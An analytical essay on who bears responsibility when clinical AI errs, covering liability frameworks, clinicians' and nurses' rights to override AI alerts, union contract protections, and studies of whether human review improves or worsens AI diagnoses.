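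One of the AMA's examples is a better argument for the shield. Software may give a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check what information it used. Punishing her would make the next error less likely only if she could have found the missing result in the patient's record.

### The October 2026 framework

The AMA had already published a liability framework on 29 October, following its guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI, as Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* The framework gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that nobody should rely on physicians to prevent clinical AI from harming patients, because physicians don't control much of how it is built and deployed, according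 to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. This sharpens the conflict between wanting final authority and wanting less liability, because the purpose of a human in the loop is to prevent such harm.

The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These clauses require the customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Suppose a jury awards Daniel $1 million and finds the developer 70% at fault and the clinic 30%. If the clinic has signed a full indemnity, it pays its own $300,000 and reimburses the developer's $700,000. The developer ends up paying none of the award, however the jury divides the fault, so it has little financial reason to fix the software.

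Small practices can seldom negotiate these terms. An opinion article from KevinMD (2026) argues that vendors' terms put the clinician's licence at risk for their models' mistakes, and that disclaiming all liability was acceptable when software scheduled appointments but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. A legislature could make indemnities for clinical AI unenforceable. This would probably achieve more than a statement of shared responsibility, because companies could otherwise use contracts to shift responsibility back to clinicians.

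Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how well AI performs, while the device makers' trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. The AMA's framework gives all these parties duties, but each can still argue that another was responsible for a particular failure.

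### Sole or shared responsibility

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance holds physicians responsible for their use of AI. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that the federation wanted the physician to be "solely liable" for harm, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. He told TechNation that the developer, vendor or buyer is often best placed to reduce a risk. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was surprised by the guidance's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

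The federation's view is easier to understand as a rule about discipline. Licensing boards can discipline a physician who used AI carelessly, but they have no power over the company that made it. A board can reasonably insist that following the software's advice is no defence, without deciding who should compensate the patient. The guidance doesn't bind courts, although a patient's lawyer could use it as evidence of what the profession expects.

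The AMA gives its own members similar warnings. Its *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically* tells physicians that they can be liable for clinical decisions informed by AI. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an AMA panel told physicians they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". Both statements describe current law, which the AMA wants to change.

The European Union has changed product liability more than the United States has. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software. The patient still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but Madeira and colleagues describe how the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. It can presume a defect if the company withholds that evidence,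 or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It can also presume the causal link if that kind of defect typically causes such damage.

These presumptions would help Daniel if no physician saw his case. They would help him less if the software was sound but the clinic photographed him in poor light or never trained its assistant. Claims over the clinic's mistakes depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement.

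For psychiatry, Madeira and colleagues propose "layered" accountability, which divides responsibility according to who controlled the risk and could have prevented the harm. Developers would answer for design, testing and foreseeable misuse. Hospitals and clinics would answer for choosing the product, checking that it works locally, training staff and monitoring results. Clinicians would answer for their judgement about the individual patient. The proposal resembles the AMA's framework but would also require clinicians to record their reasons for following or overriding AI in decisions such as compulsory admission.

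Shared liability can also make it harder for patients to sue. Daniel might have to sue three parties, each with its own lawyers and experts, and each blaming the other two. A legislature could let him recover the full damages from any party at fault and leave the parties to divide the amount among themselves afterwards. Some US states already allow this in other injury cases.

### Does liability make anybody check?

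The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this person protects the system and the company behind it. The reviewer with twelve seconds per case is in this position, because she is unlikely to catch a subtle error but the developer and the hospital can blame her for signing off on it.

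The usual reply is that somebody must have a reason to check the AI's results. If the ophthalmologist faced no consequences for missing Daniel's disease, she might approve every result without checking it. The AMA's proposed liability shield could have this effect if it protected physicians who never looked at the photograph.

But liability encourages care only if the person who faces it can reduce the risk. Suppose that an extra minute on each photograph costs $5 and catches one more serious case in every 2,000, and that a missed case costs $500,000 in compensation. Each extra case caught then costs $10,000, so the hospital should pay for the extra minute, but an ophthalmologist with a fixed queue can't decide to take it. Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of physicians they employ, so they have some reason to slow the queue. They have less reason when the physician is an independent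 contractor, and they don't share the risk to her licence in either case.

Fear of liability can also make care worse. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because of legal pressure. Defensive practice was more strongly associated with being younger, less experienced and female than with having faced a complaint. The survey wasn't about AI and covered only one country, but it suggests that a psychiatrist might follow a risk score because doing so is easier to defend, even when her patient gives her good reason to doubt it.

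In its response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the AMA said that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. This hesitation can keep good software from patients, but it also helps protect them from bad software. The AMA's concern is therefore a reason to limit physicians' liability only for products with sound evidence behind them.

A law could respond to both the objection and the reply by making a physician's liability depend on her working conditions. She would be liable for a careless reading, as she is now, only if the hospital could show that she had the photograph, enough time to read it and freedom to disagree with the software. Otherwise, the hospital would pay for errors that a proper review would have caught, while the developer would remain liable for defects that no reviewer could reasonably detect. The hospital's computer records would usually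 show how long she had the photograph open, but not how well she looked at it.

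## How can clinicians refuse or override AI at work?

A hospital can make it hard for clinicians to disagree with its software even if it tells them they are free to do so. It can turn an alert into an order, require a supervisor's permission to ignore it, or score staff on how fast they work. Most of the documented disputes involve nurses, who often have to carry out protocols that someone else approved.

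### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

Many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one alert, for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who was helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter. The woman's kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, so he refused even when the charge nurse insisted. He got his way only because a physician happened to overhear them and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

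Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed an alert she thought was wrong. She believed the software had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia, but understood that she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection, and the test was negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* also reports the hospital's position that the protocol was only recommended and that the hospital disciplines nurses for an override only if it is "blatantly against standards of care".

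Sepsis is dangerous enough to justify testing some patients who turn out not to have it, so one negative test doesn't show that the alert was unreasonable. The confusion about the rules is more worrying, because a nurse who thinks she needs permission will act as if she does, regardless of the hospital's policy.

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 nurses. Of these, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' interests. Among those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the software, 34% needed permission to override it and 31% were not allowed to. The union campaigns against this technology, so the nurses who answered may not be typical.

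The union's second survey, in 2024, covered 2,300 members. According to Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), 12% of the nurses, about 280, had shift handovers that involved AI, and 48% of that group said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments. Healthcare Brew instead reports the 48% as a share of all 2,300 members.

Even when nurses are free to disagree with an alert, checking it takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

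Beebe had more success opposing the BioButton, a sensor that patients wear on their chests. Her union's contract let her ask for a formal discussion before UC Davis introduced it. She objected that it was supposed to help detect strokes but didn't measure early signs such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The pilot's results probably influenced that decision more than the nurses' objections did.

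### Scores and schedules

Employers also use AI to manage clinicians' time. Nurses in Kaiser's call centres told The Markup (2026) that the length of their calls affects their monthly performance scores and that software predicts each day whether they are being unproductive. Kaiser has also used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice.

Such a system is harder to override than an alert because it makes no recommendation about any one patient. Suppose a nurse is expected to average ten minutes per call and spends half an hour with a caller who is thinking about suicide. To get back to that average, she has to save 20 minutes, perhaps by cutting two minutes from each of the next ten calls. Nobody has told her to shorten those particular calls, so she has no instruction to refuse.

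Scheduling software can leave staff with nobody to appeal to. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone who could override the schedule and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work. Jacobin reports that managers also use AI to eliminate the overlap between shifts. The next nurse still receives the patient's records but can no longer ask the previous nurse questions.

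In July 2026 California legislators were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated care. The bill could help a nurse who ignores a sepsis alert, but it might not help the call-centre nurse, because a long call isn't clearly an override.

### What UK regulators expect

The UK's Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten organisations that regulate health professionals across the country and social workers in England. *Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Authority commissioned in February 2026. The 38 participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators, but no professionals who use AI, because a government commission was consulting them separately. The April report presents its findings as a starting point, not formal recommendations.

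Participants generally thought that professionals needed help applying their existing standards to AI more than new principles. A professional who signs a record is responsible for its accuracy, whether a typist or a program wrote it. The report suggests that regulators could require professionals to confirm that a tool is approved for the intended use, follow the guidance on using it, check its output for "face validity" and report errors. Employers would then need to provide a way to report them.

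Checking face validity means asking whether the output looks plausible, and two of the workshop's scenarios show how little this can achieve. In one, a social worker with a heavy caseload skims an AI summary for a couple of minutes and files it. The summary wrongly records that her client, Kai, has had suicidal thoughts, which leads to an urgent and distressing mental health assessment. The error looks plausible, so to catch it the social worker would have to compare the summary with her memory of the conversation. In the other scenario, software marks a tumour on a scan where a radiographer, Lewis, sees nothing, and the software may be right even though its output looks wrong to him.

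Smith and colleagues warn of a "perfect storm" in which employers require or encourage AI, professionals cannot effectively challenge it, and they remain personally responsible for the result. The workshop's most practical suggestion was guidance that a professional could show her employer when telling them "you have to give me time to do the appropriate assurances". If her regulator requires her to check each summary, she has a reason to refuse a caseload that makes checking impossible. But these regulators mostly have power over individuals rather than employers. If her employer ignores her, the same guidance could be used against her when she misses an error.

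### Five sources of protection

Suppose a US hospital requires staff to start fluids after every sepsis alert. Grace, a nurse, refuses because her patient's kidneys are failing, and Tom, the physician on duty, supports her. The hospital gives both a written warning.

| Protection | Whom it covers | Who would handle the dispute | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | Members of the profession | A professional body or licensing board, occasionally a court | A defence if someone complains about the clinician |
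| Medical staff self-government | Mostly physicians | The medical staff and the hospital's board | A better protocol |
| Corporate practice laws | Mostly physicians, in some states | A licensing board, attorney general or court | Less control by a company |
| Accreditation | Everyone at an accredited hospital | The accreditor | Changes to the hospital's procedures |
| Union contract | Staff in the bargaining unit | An arbitrator | Withdrawal of the warning |

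Under the American Psychological Association's current ethics code, psychologists whose employer's demands conflict with their professional duties must explain the conflict, state their commitment to the code and take reasonable steps to resolve the matter. They also remain responsible for interpreting psychological tests even if an automated service scores them. A psychologist whose clinic told her to copy a program's interpretation without reading it could therefore refuse, and could point out that many licensing boards enforce these duties. The association's revision of the code could extend these duties to AI that proposes diagnoses or ranks patients by risk. It could also make it unethical to sign more AI-written reports than one has time to read.

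However, an ethics code binds the psychologist but not the clinic, and the codes for Grace's and Tom's professions have the same weakness. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes support a wrongful dismissal claim, but it ruled against the physician who brought the case.

Tom could also ask his colleagues to change the sepsis protocol so that an alert leads to an examination before anybody gives fluids. Physicians in US hospitals govern part of their own work through an organised medical staff, which has its own bylaws and advises the hospital's board on who may practise there. Medicare allows hospitals to use standing protocols only if the medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy have approved them. The change would also help Grace, although nurses do not usually belong to the medical staff.

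The AMA wrote a toolkit with the advisory firm Manatt Health to help hospitals govern AI. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that a hospital's policy should at least list permitted and prohibited uses and provide training for everyone who uses AI. Physicians could use the same policy to specify who may override each tool. They usually have less say over shifts and productivity targets, and a hospital that employs Tom may be able to dismiss him without consulting the medical staff.

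In many states, laws against the corporate practice of medicine bar a business without a medical licence from practising medicine through physicians it employs or controls. Companies often work around this by leaving the practice in a physician's name and controlling it through a management contract. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates opposed contracts and ownership structures that give unlicensed companies "direct or de facto control", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. They also wanted more openness about who owns a practice and what its management contract allows.

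The policy on corporate medicine isn't specifically about AI, but software could give a company this kind of control. If the company chooses a program that sets the length of each appointment, it can change how physicians practise without giving them any instructions. A 2025 California law bars private equity groups and hedge funds from deciding how many patients a physician sees in a given period. The law wouldn't help Tom, because his warning came from a hospital, and many states exempt hospitals from the wider ban on corporate practice.

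Accreditors inspect hospitals against published standards, and US hospitals can use accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, which the AMA helped to found. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, covering governance, monitoring and training. The commission could go further and require hospitals to let staff depart from an AI recommendation if they record why. Hospitals would have a strong reason to comply, since losing accreditation could threaten their Medicare income. Grace could report her hospital to the commission, which forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting. But its inspectors would examine the hospital's procedures, not decide whether to withdraw her warning.

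### What nurses' contracts say

A union contract is the protection best suited to Grace's dispute. At Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, the nurses' contract bars management from requiring AI that would "conflict with or override the reasonable clinical decision making of Employees". Under such a clause, Grace could file a grievance, and an arbitrator could eventually decide whether her refusal was reasonable. She wouldn't have to prove that she was right. Without such a clause, a nurse in Beebe's position would be safe only if the test result confirmed her judgement.

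Montefiore's nurses won their clause after a 41-day strike in early 2026 that involved about 15,000 New York nurses. Fortune (2026) reports that the new contract at NewYork-Presbyterian, where the strike lasted longest, included safeguards on AI for the first time. Nurses there may use their own clinical judgement if they disagree with an AI recommendation.

Other contracts give nurses a role before the software arrives. *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that nurses at 17 hospitals won a say in how new technology is introduced, so that it "enhances, not diminishes, patient care". *Davis nurses approve first contract* (National Nurses United) describes the same protection at a California hospital. Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital can review AI before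 it is introduced. These rights are weaker than a veto, but a hospital can change its plans more easily before it has paid for the software.

Clauses on job losses are weaker. At NewYork-Presbyterian, if AI "directly causes" a reduction in staff, the hospital and the nurses' union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, objects that this guarantees discussions but no jobs. He writes for a socialist website that is hostile to the union's leaders, but the clause's wording supports his objection.

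Montefiore soon tested a similar clause. Twelve of its nurses worked in utilisation review, where they read patients' charts and made the case for insurers to cover their care. When they returned from the strike, they had to use a tool from the company Datavant. According to Prism (2026), they assumed it was there to clear the backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reports that on 28 May the hospital wrote to all twelve to say their jobs would end in 45 days. Their contract let them use their seniority to apply for other posts, though some chose to retire.

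The union filed a grievance because Montefiore had not met with the nurses about the change. The hospital calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and describes Datavant's product as a nonclinical program for paperwork. Its managers also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website. The nurses have since filed a second grievance because they suspect managers are doing some of the work Datavant was meant to take over.

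A better clause would cover any automated or outsourced system, whatever its maker calls it, and require the hospital to find out how the system works before signing a contract. It would also need to require more than a meeting. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, who lost her job after 39 years at the hospital, asked for a licensed nurse to keep the final review. An arbitrator could enforce that requirement more easily than a promise to discuss.

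Nurses who win a dispute may still wait for payment. Schreiber reports that an arbitrator awarded NewYork-Presbyterian nurses about $400,000 over understaffing, and that the hospital appealed and had paid nothing by late February. Most US nurses have no union, and psychologists in private practice have no employer to bargain with.

### Can a right not to use AI last?

In its 2019 payment policy, the AMA opposes making AI use a condition of being licensed, joining an insurer's network or getting paid, but only while standards are "in flux".

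A court could make AI compulsory in practice without any of these mandates, because the standard of care used to judge negligence can come to include a new tool. A court can also set that standard before the profession agrees to it. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't then require it for patients under 40.

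Some AI may already be good enough that ignoring it could count as substandard care. A system called Concern estimates patients' risk from patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they check a patient or note that he "seems off". In a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients, it was associated with a 35.6% lower risk of death, according to CU Anschutz. If other hospitals got similar results, a physician who ignored all its warnings on principle would have trouble defending herself. A licensing board could discipline her without a rule about AI, because it can already act against substandard care.

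A general right to avoid AI probably won't last for tools that clearly save lives, and it shouldn't. The right to override a particular recommendation is different, because the standard of care is what a careful clinician would do for this patient, which may mean departing from advice that is right for most others. Giving fluids quickly is ordinary treatment for sepsis, but Hart was right to question it because his patient's kidneys were failing.

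The AMA could therefore replace its opposition to mandates with two narrower demands. First, whoever requires an AI tool should show beforehand that it improves patients' health in the setting where it will be used. Otherwise, an insurer might require a program mainly because it reduces claims. Second, nobody should make a clinician's licence or payment depend on agreeing with the software. An insurer could reasonably pay only for eye screening that uses a proven program, but it shouldn't pay doctors a bonus for diagnoses that match the program's.

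### Will clinicians be strong enough to resist?

In his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, the cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that AI would give doctors more time with their patients. He knew employers might instead use the time to "squeeze clinicians more", and called on clinicians to resist. In *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) argue that this hope is naive.

Sparrow and Hatherley argue that hospitals under pressure to cut costs will use any time that AI saves to treat more patients, because managers can measure time per patient more easily than care. To resist, clinicians would have to be confident and united, but AI is likely to make them less so. It makes skills that took years to learn redundant, and it may split complex jobs into tasks for people with less training. It also moves authority to those who run the computer systems and makes staff easier to monitor. AI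 would therefore weaken clinicians just when Topol needs them to fight. Sparrow and Hatherley add that US doctors failed to stop the spread of bad electronic records or managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs.

Kaiser's call-centre scores and Montefiore's layoffs fit this prediction well. The evidence on saved time is less clear. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, uses an AI agent called Sofiya to phone patients before a heart procedure. The head of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week, but a nurse testified that staff still have to check its work. Studies of software that writes clinical notes have found that it saves between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day. A hospital could test Sparrow and Hatherley's prediction by publishing how much of the saved time staff spent with patients.

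Treating more patients can be a good use of the time. Sparrow and Hatherley acknowledge that public hospitals may do it to improve access to care. A patient who has waited months for a first appointment may gain more from it than another patient loses from a shorter visit.

The best reply to their argument about power is that AI can also unite clinicians. The New York strike was also about pay and staffing, but the nurses gained written limits on AI. Clinicians also have bargaining power as long as the law requires a licensed person to give the order or sign the record, because a hospital can't easily replace everyone who refuses. Doctors' fight against managed care did not fail completely, since the backlash of the 1990s led many states to let patients appeal insurers' denials to outside reviewers.

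This bargaining power may not last. New York's nurses won their clauses while hospitals still needed them at the bedside. The twelve nurses at Montefiore mostly worked with records and insurers, and the hospital evidently thought it could manage without them. If more states let software act without a clinician's signature, as Utah has begun to do, other clinicians could end up in the same position. Unions therefore have good reason to bargain over AI now, and to ask for terms that an arbitrator can still enforce when hospitals need fewer of their members.

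## Does keeping a human in charge improve decisions?

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases and gets 80 of them wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30 of these errors but also overturns 50 right answers, 100 decisions end up wrong. If another reviewer corrects 50 errors and overturns 20 right answers, 50 end up wrong.

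Human reviewers find it harder to improve on the AI's decisions as the software gets better, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its right answers, then review helps when *c* × *p* is greater than *w* × (1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors.

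| AI's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Share of right answers she can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | 1 in 23 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 198 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 1,998 |

The count gives every error equal weight, although some matter far more than others. A reviewer who prevents one fatal overdose but orders ten needless blood tests raises the count by nine, yet has probably done more good than harm.

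### Physicians with AI and AI alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases to see whether GPT-4, a large language model, improved their diagnoses. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could use it made little use of answers that were better than their own. In a later trial on managing patients' care, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but they took longer and didn't clearly beat the model alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

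One explanation was that physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore customised GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the physician's and comment on the differences. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. The customised chatbot helped the physicians, but there is no sign that they improved on its answers.

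The same trial also reversed the roles, so that physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, though some of the gain may have come from simply taking a second look. Most professional bodies could accept software that checks a physician's decision, because the physician still makes it.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The trials' findings about physicians may hold for longer. But these physicians consulted the AI and wrote their own answers, whereas under the AMA's rule and in insurers' reviews, the AI produces an answer and a person accepts or overrides it.

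### When the AI is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that comes closer to that arrangement. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was right, the figures were 79.7% and 82.3%.

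These results can be used to estimate roughly how often the AI must be wrong for review to reduce errors. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions but departed from 17.7% of right ones. By the formula above, their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about half of cases. This calculation probably understates how well radiologists perform, because neighbouring ratings on the scale can lead to the same treatment. But it suggests that even experts may add little to software that is usually right.

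Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then six written cases. Half the physicians could consult accurate AI suggestions on every case, while the other half could consult suggestions that contained planted errors in three cases. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that the first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test that wasn't in the information given to the physicians. Only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who saw them. Everyone took the course, however, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

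Automation bias alone can't make a reviewed AI less accurate than an unreviewed one, since a reviewer who accepts everything leaves the AI's results unchanged. But the bias can leave patients worse off than if a physician had worked without AI, even when the physician could do the task alone.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, showed both effects. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten.

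In the first block, participants using the AI were right 81% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. In the last block, they were right 58% of the time, which means they corrected more than half of the AI's errors. But half the participants also classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and those unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. From the second block onwards, participants would have been more accurate without the AI. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI was getting worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly.

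The experiment tested an extreme case, an AI that was wrong ten times in a row, and the participants had no patient to examine. It still raises a problem for the AMA's definition of a qualified human as a physician who could do the task without AI. That ability is useful, but these participants had it and often failed to use it once the AI had given an answer. They also lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI.

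Automation bias does less damage when the software is accurate. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI that was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell in 32 assessments, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, put the rate of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, though there were few cases to compare.

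Doctors may also rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a chatbot prepared assessments for specialists. Their clinical notes were indistinguishable from those of specialists without the chatbot, so they evidently weren't copying the AI. They may have read its assessments critically, or they may have ignored them, in which case even a good assessment wouldn't have helped the patient.

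### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest case for combining people with AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in much of Europe. For the rest, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

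Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results reported by ecancer had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. A radiologist read every scan, so humans remained in charge. Few studies in this field involve as many real patients.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so detecting more cancers isn't always good. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between two screenings and are often the ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good reason to think that AI-supported screening is at least as safe as the usual method, but it is too early to know whether it saves more lives.

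The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed to the result. They may have dismissed hundreds of the software's false alarms, or some cancers it had correctly marked. The researchers could count both in the data they already have. A future trial could include a group in which software alone cleared the lowest-risk scans, where a radiologist has the fewest errors to find.

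### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

The radiologists in these studies learned to read scans before they had AI, and their ability to correct it may not last. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews research including a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

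If AI caused this, then within months doctors lost about a fifth of their ability to find adenomas. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have been busier. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect will be.

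In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying how a North American hospital system used AI to plan radiation treatment, through interviews, workshops and observed work sessions with 42 professionals. Planning became 15% faster and staff grew more confident, but after some months specialists began to worry. One described their intuition as "rusting" and admitted, "I approve too quickly". The researchers didn't test whether these specialists had become worse at planning without AI, and people aren't always good judges of their own decline. But approving too quickly is itself a problem for someone whose job is to catch the software's mistakes.

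Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that meaningful oversight requires a person who can judge independently of the machine. If they are right, a hospital that relies on human oversight also has to pay to maintain its staff's skills.

### Emanuel's argument for autonomous AI

In August 2026 JAMA, the AMA's journal, published an opinion piece that challenged the AMA's policy. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser on health policy, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone may soon provide better care in parts of medicine than physicians who use AI. Neal Khosla runs a virtual primary care company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests don't make the evidence wrong, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

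The argument starts from the claim that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the studies behind this claim.

| Task | AI's result | Physicians' result | Setting |
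|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history | Favourable ratings in 85% of cases (Google's AMIE) | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Naming the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex real cases |
| Choosing tests to reach a diagnosis | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's system) | No colleagues, textbooks or internet | 56 difficult cases |
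| Adjusting insulin | Best dose in a median of 15 days (a voice-based AI) | More than 56 days | Randomised trial with patients |

Some of these comparisons are unfair to physicians, who normally look things up and ask colleagues about difficult cases. The insulin trial is the most persuasive because it involved real patients. Some of the AI's advantage may have come from being available whenever a dose needed changing, but patients benefit from that too. Newer systems than those in the table now exist and may do better. This premise is at least plausible for tasks where the AI has the information it needs.

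Emanuel and his co-authors argue that human review is likely to make such an AI's decisions worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans with AI improved results on tasks where the humans were better, but on tasks where the AI was better, the combination did significantly worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

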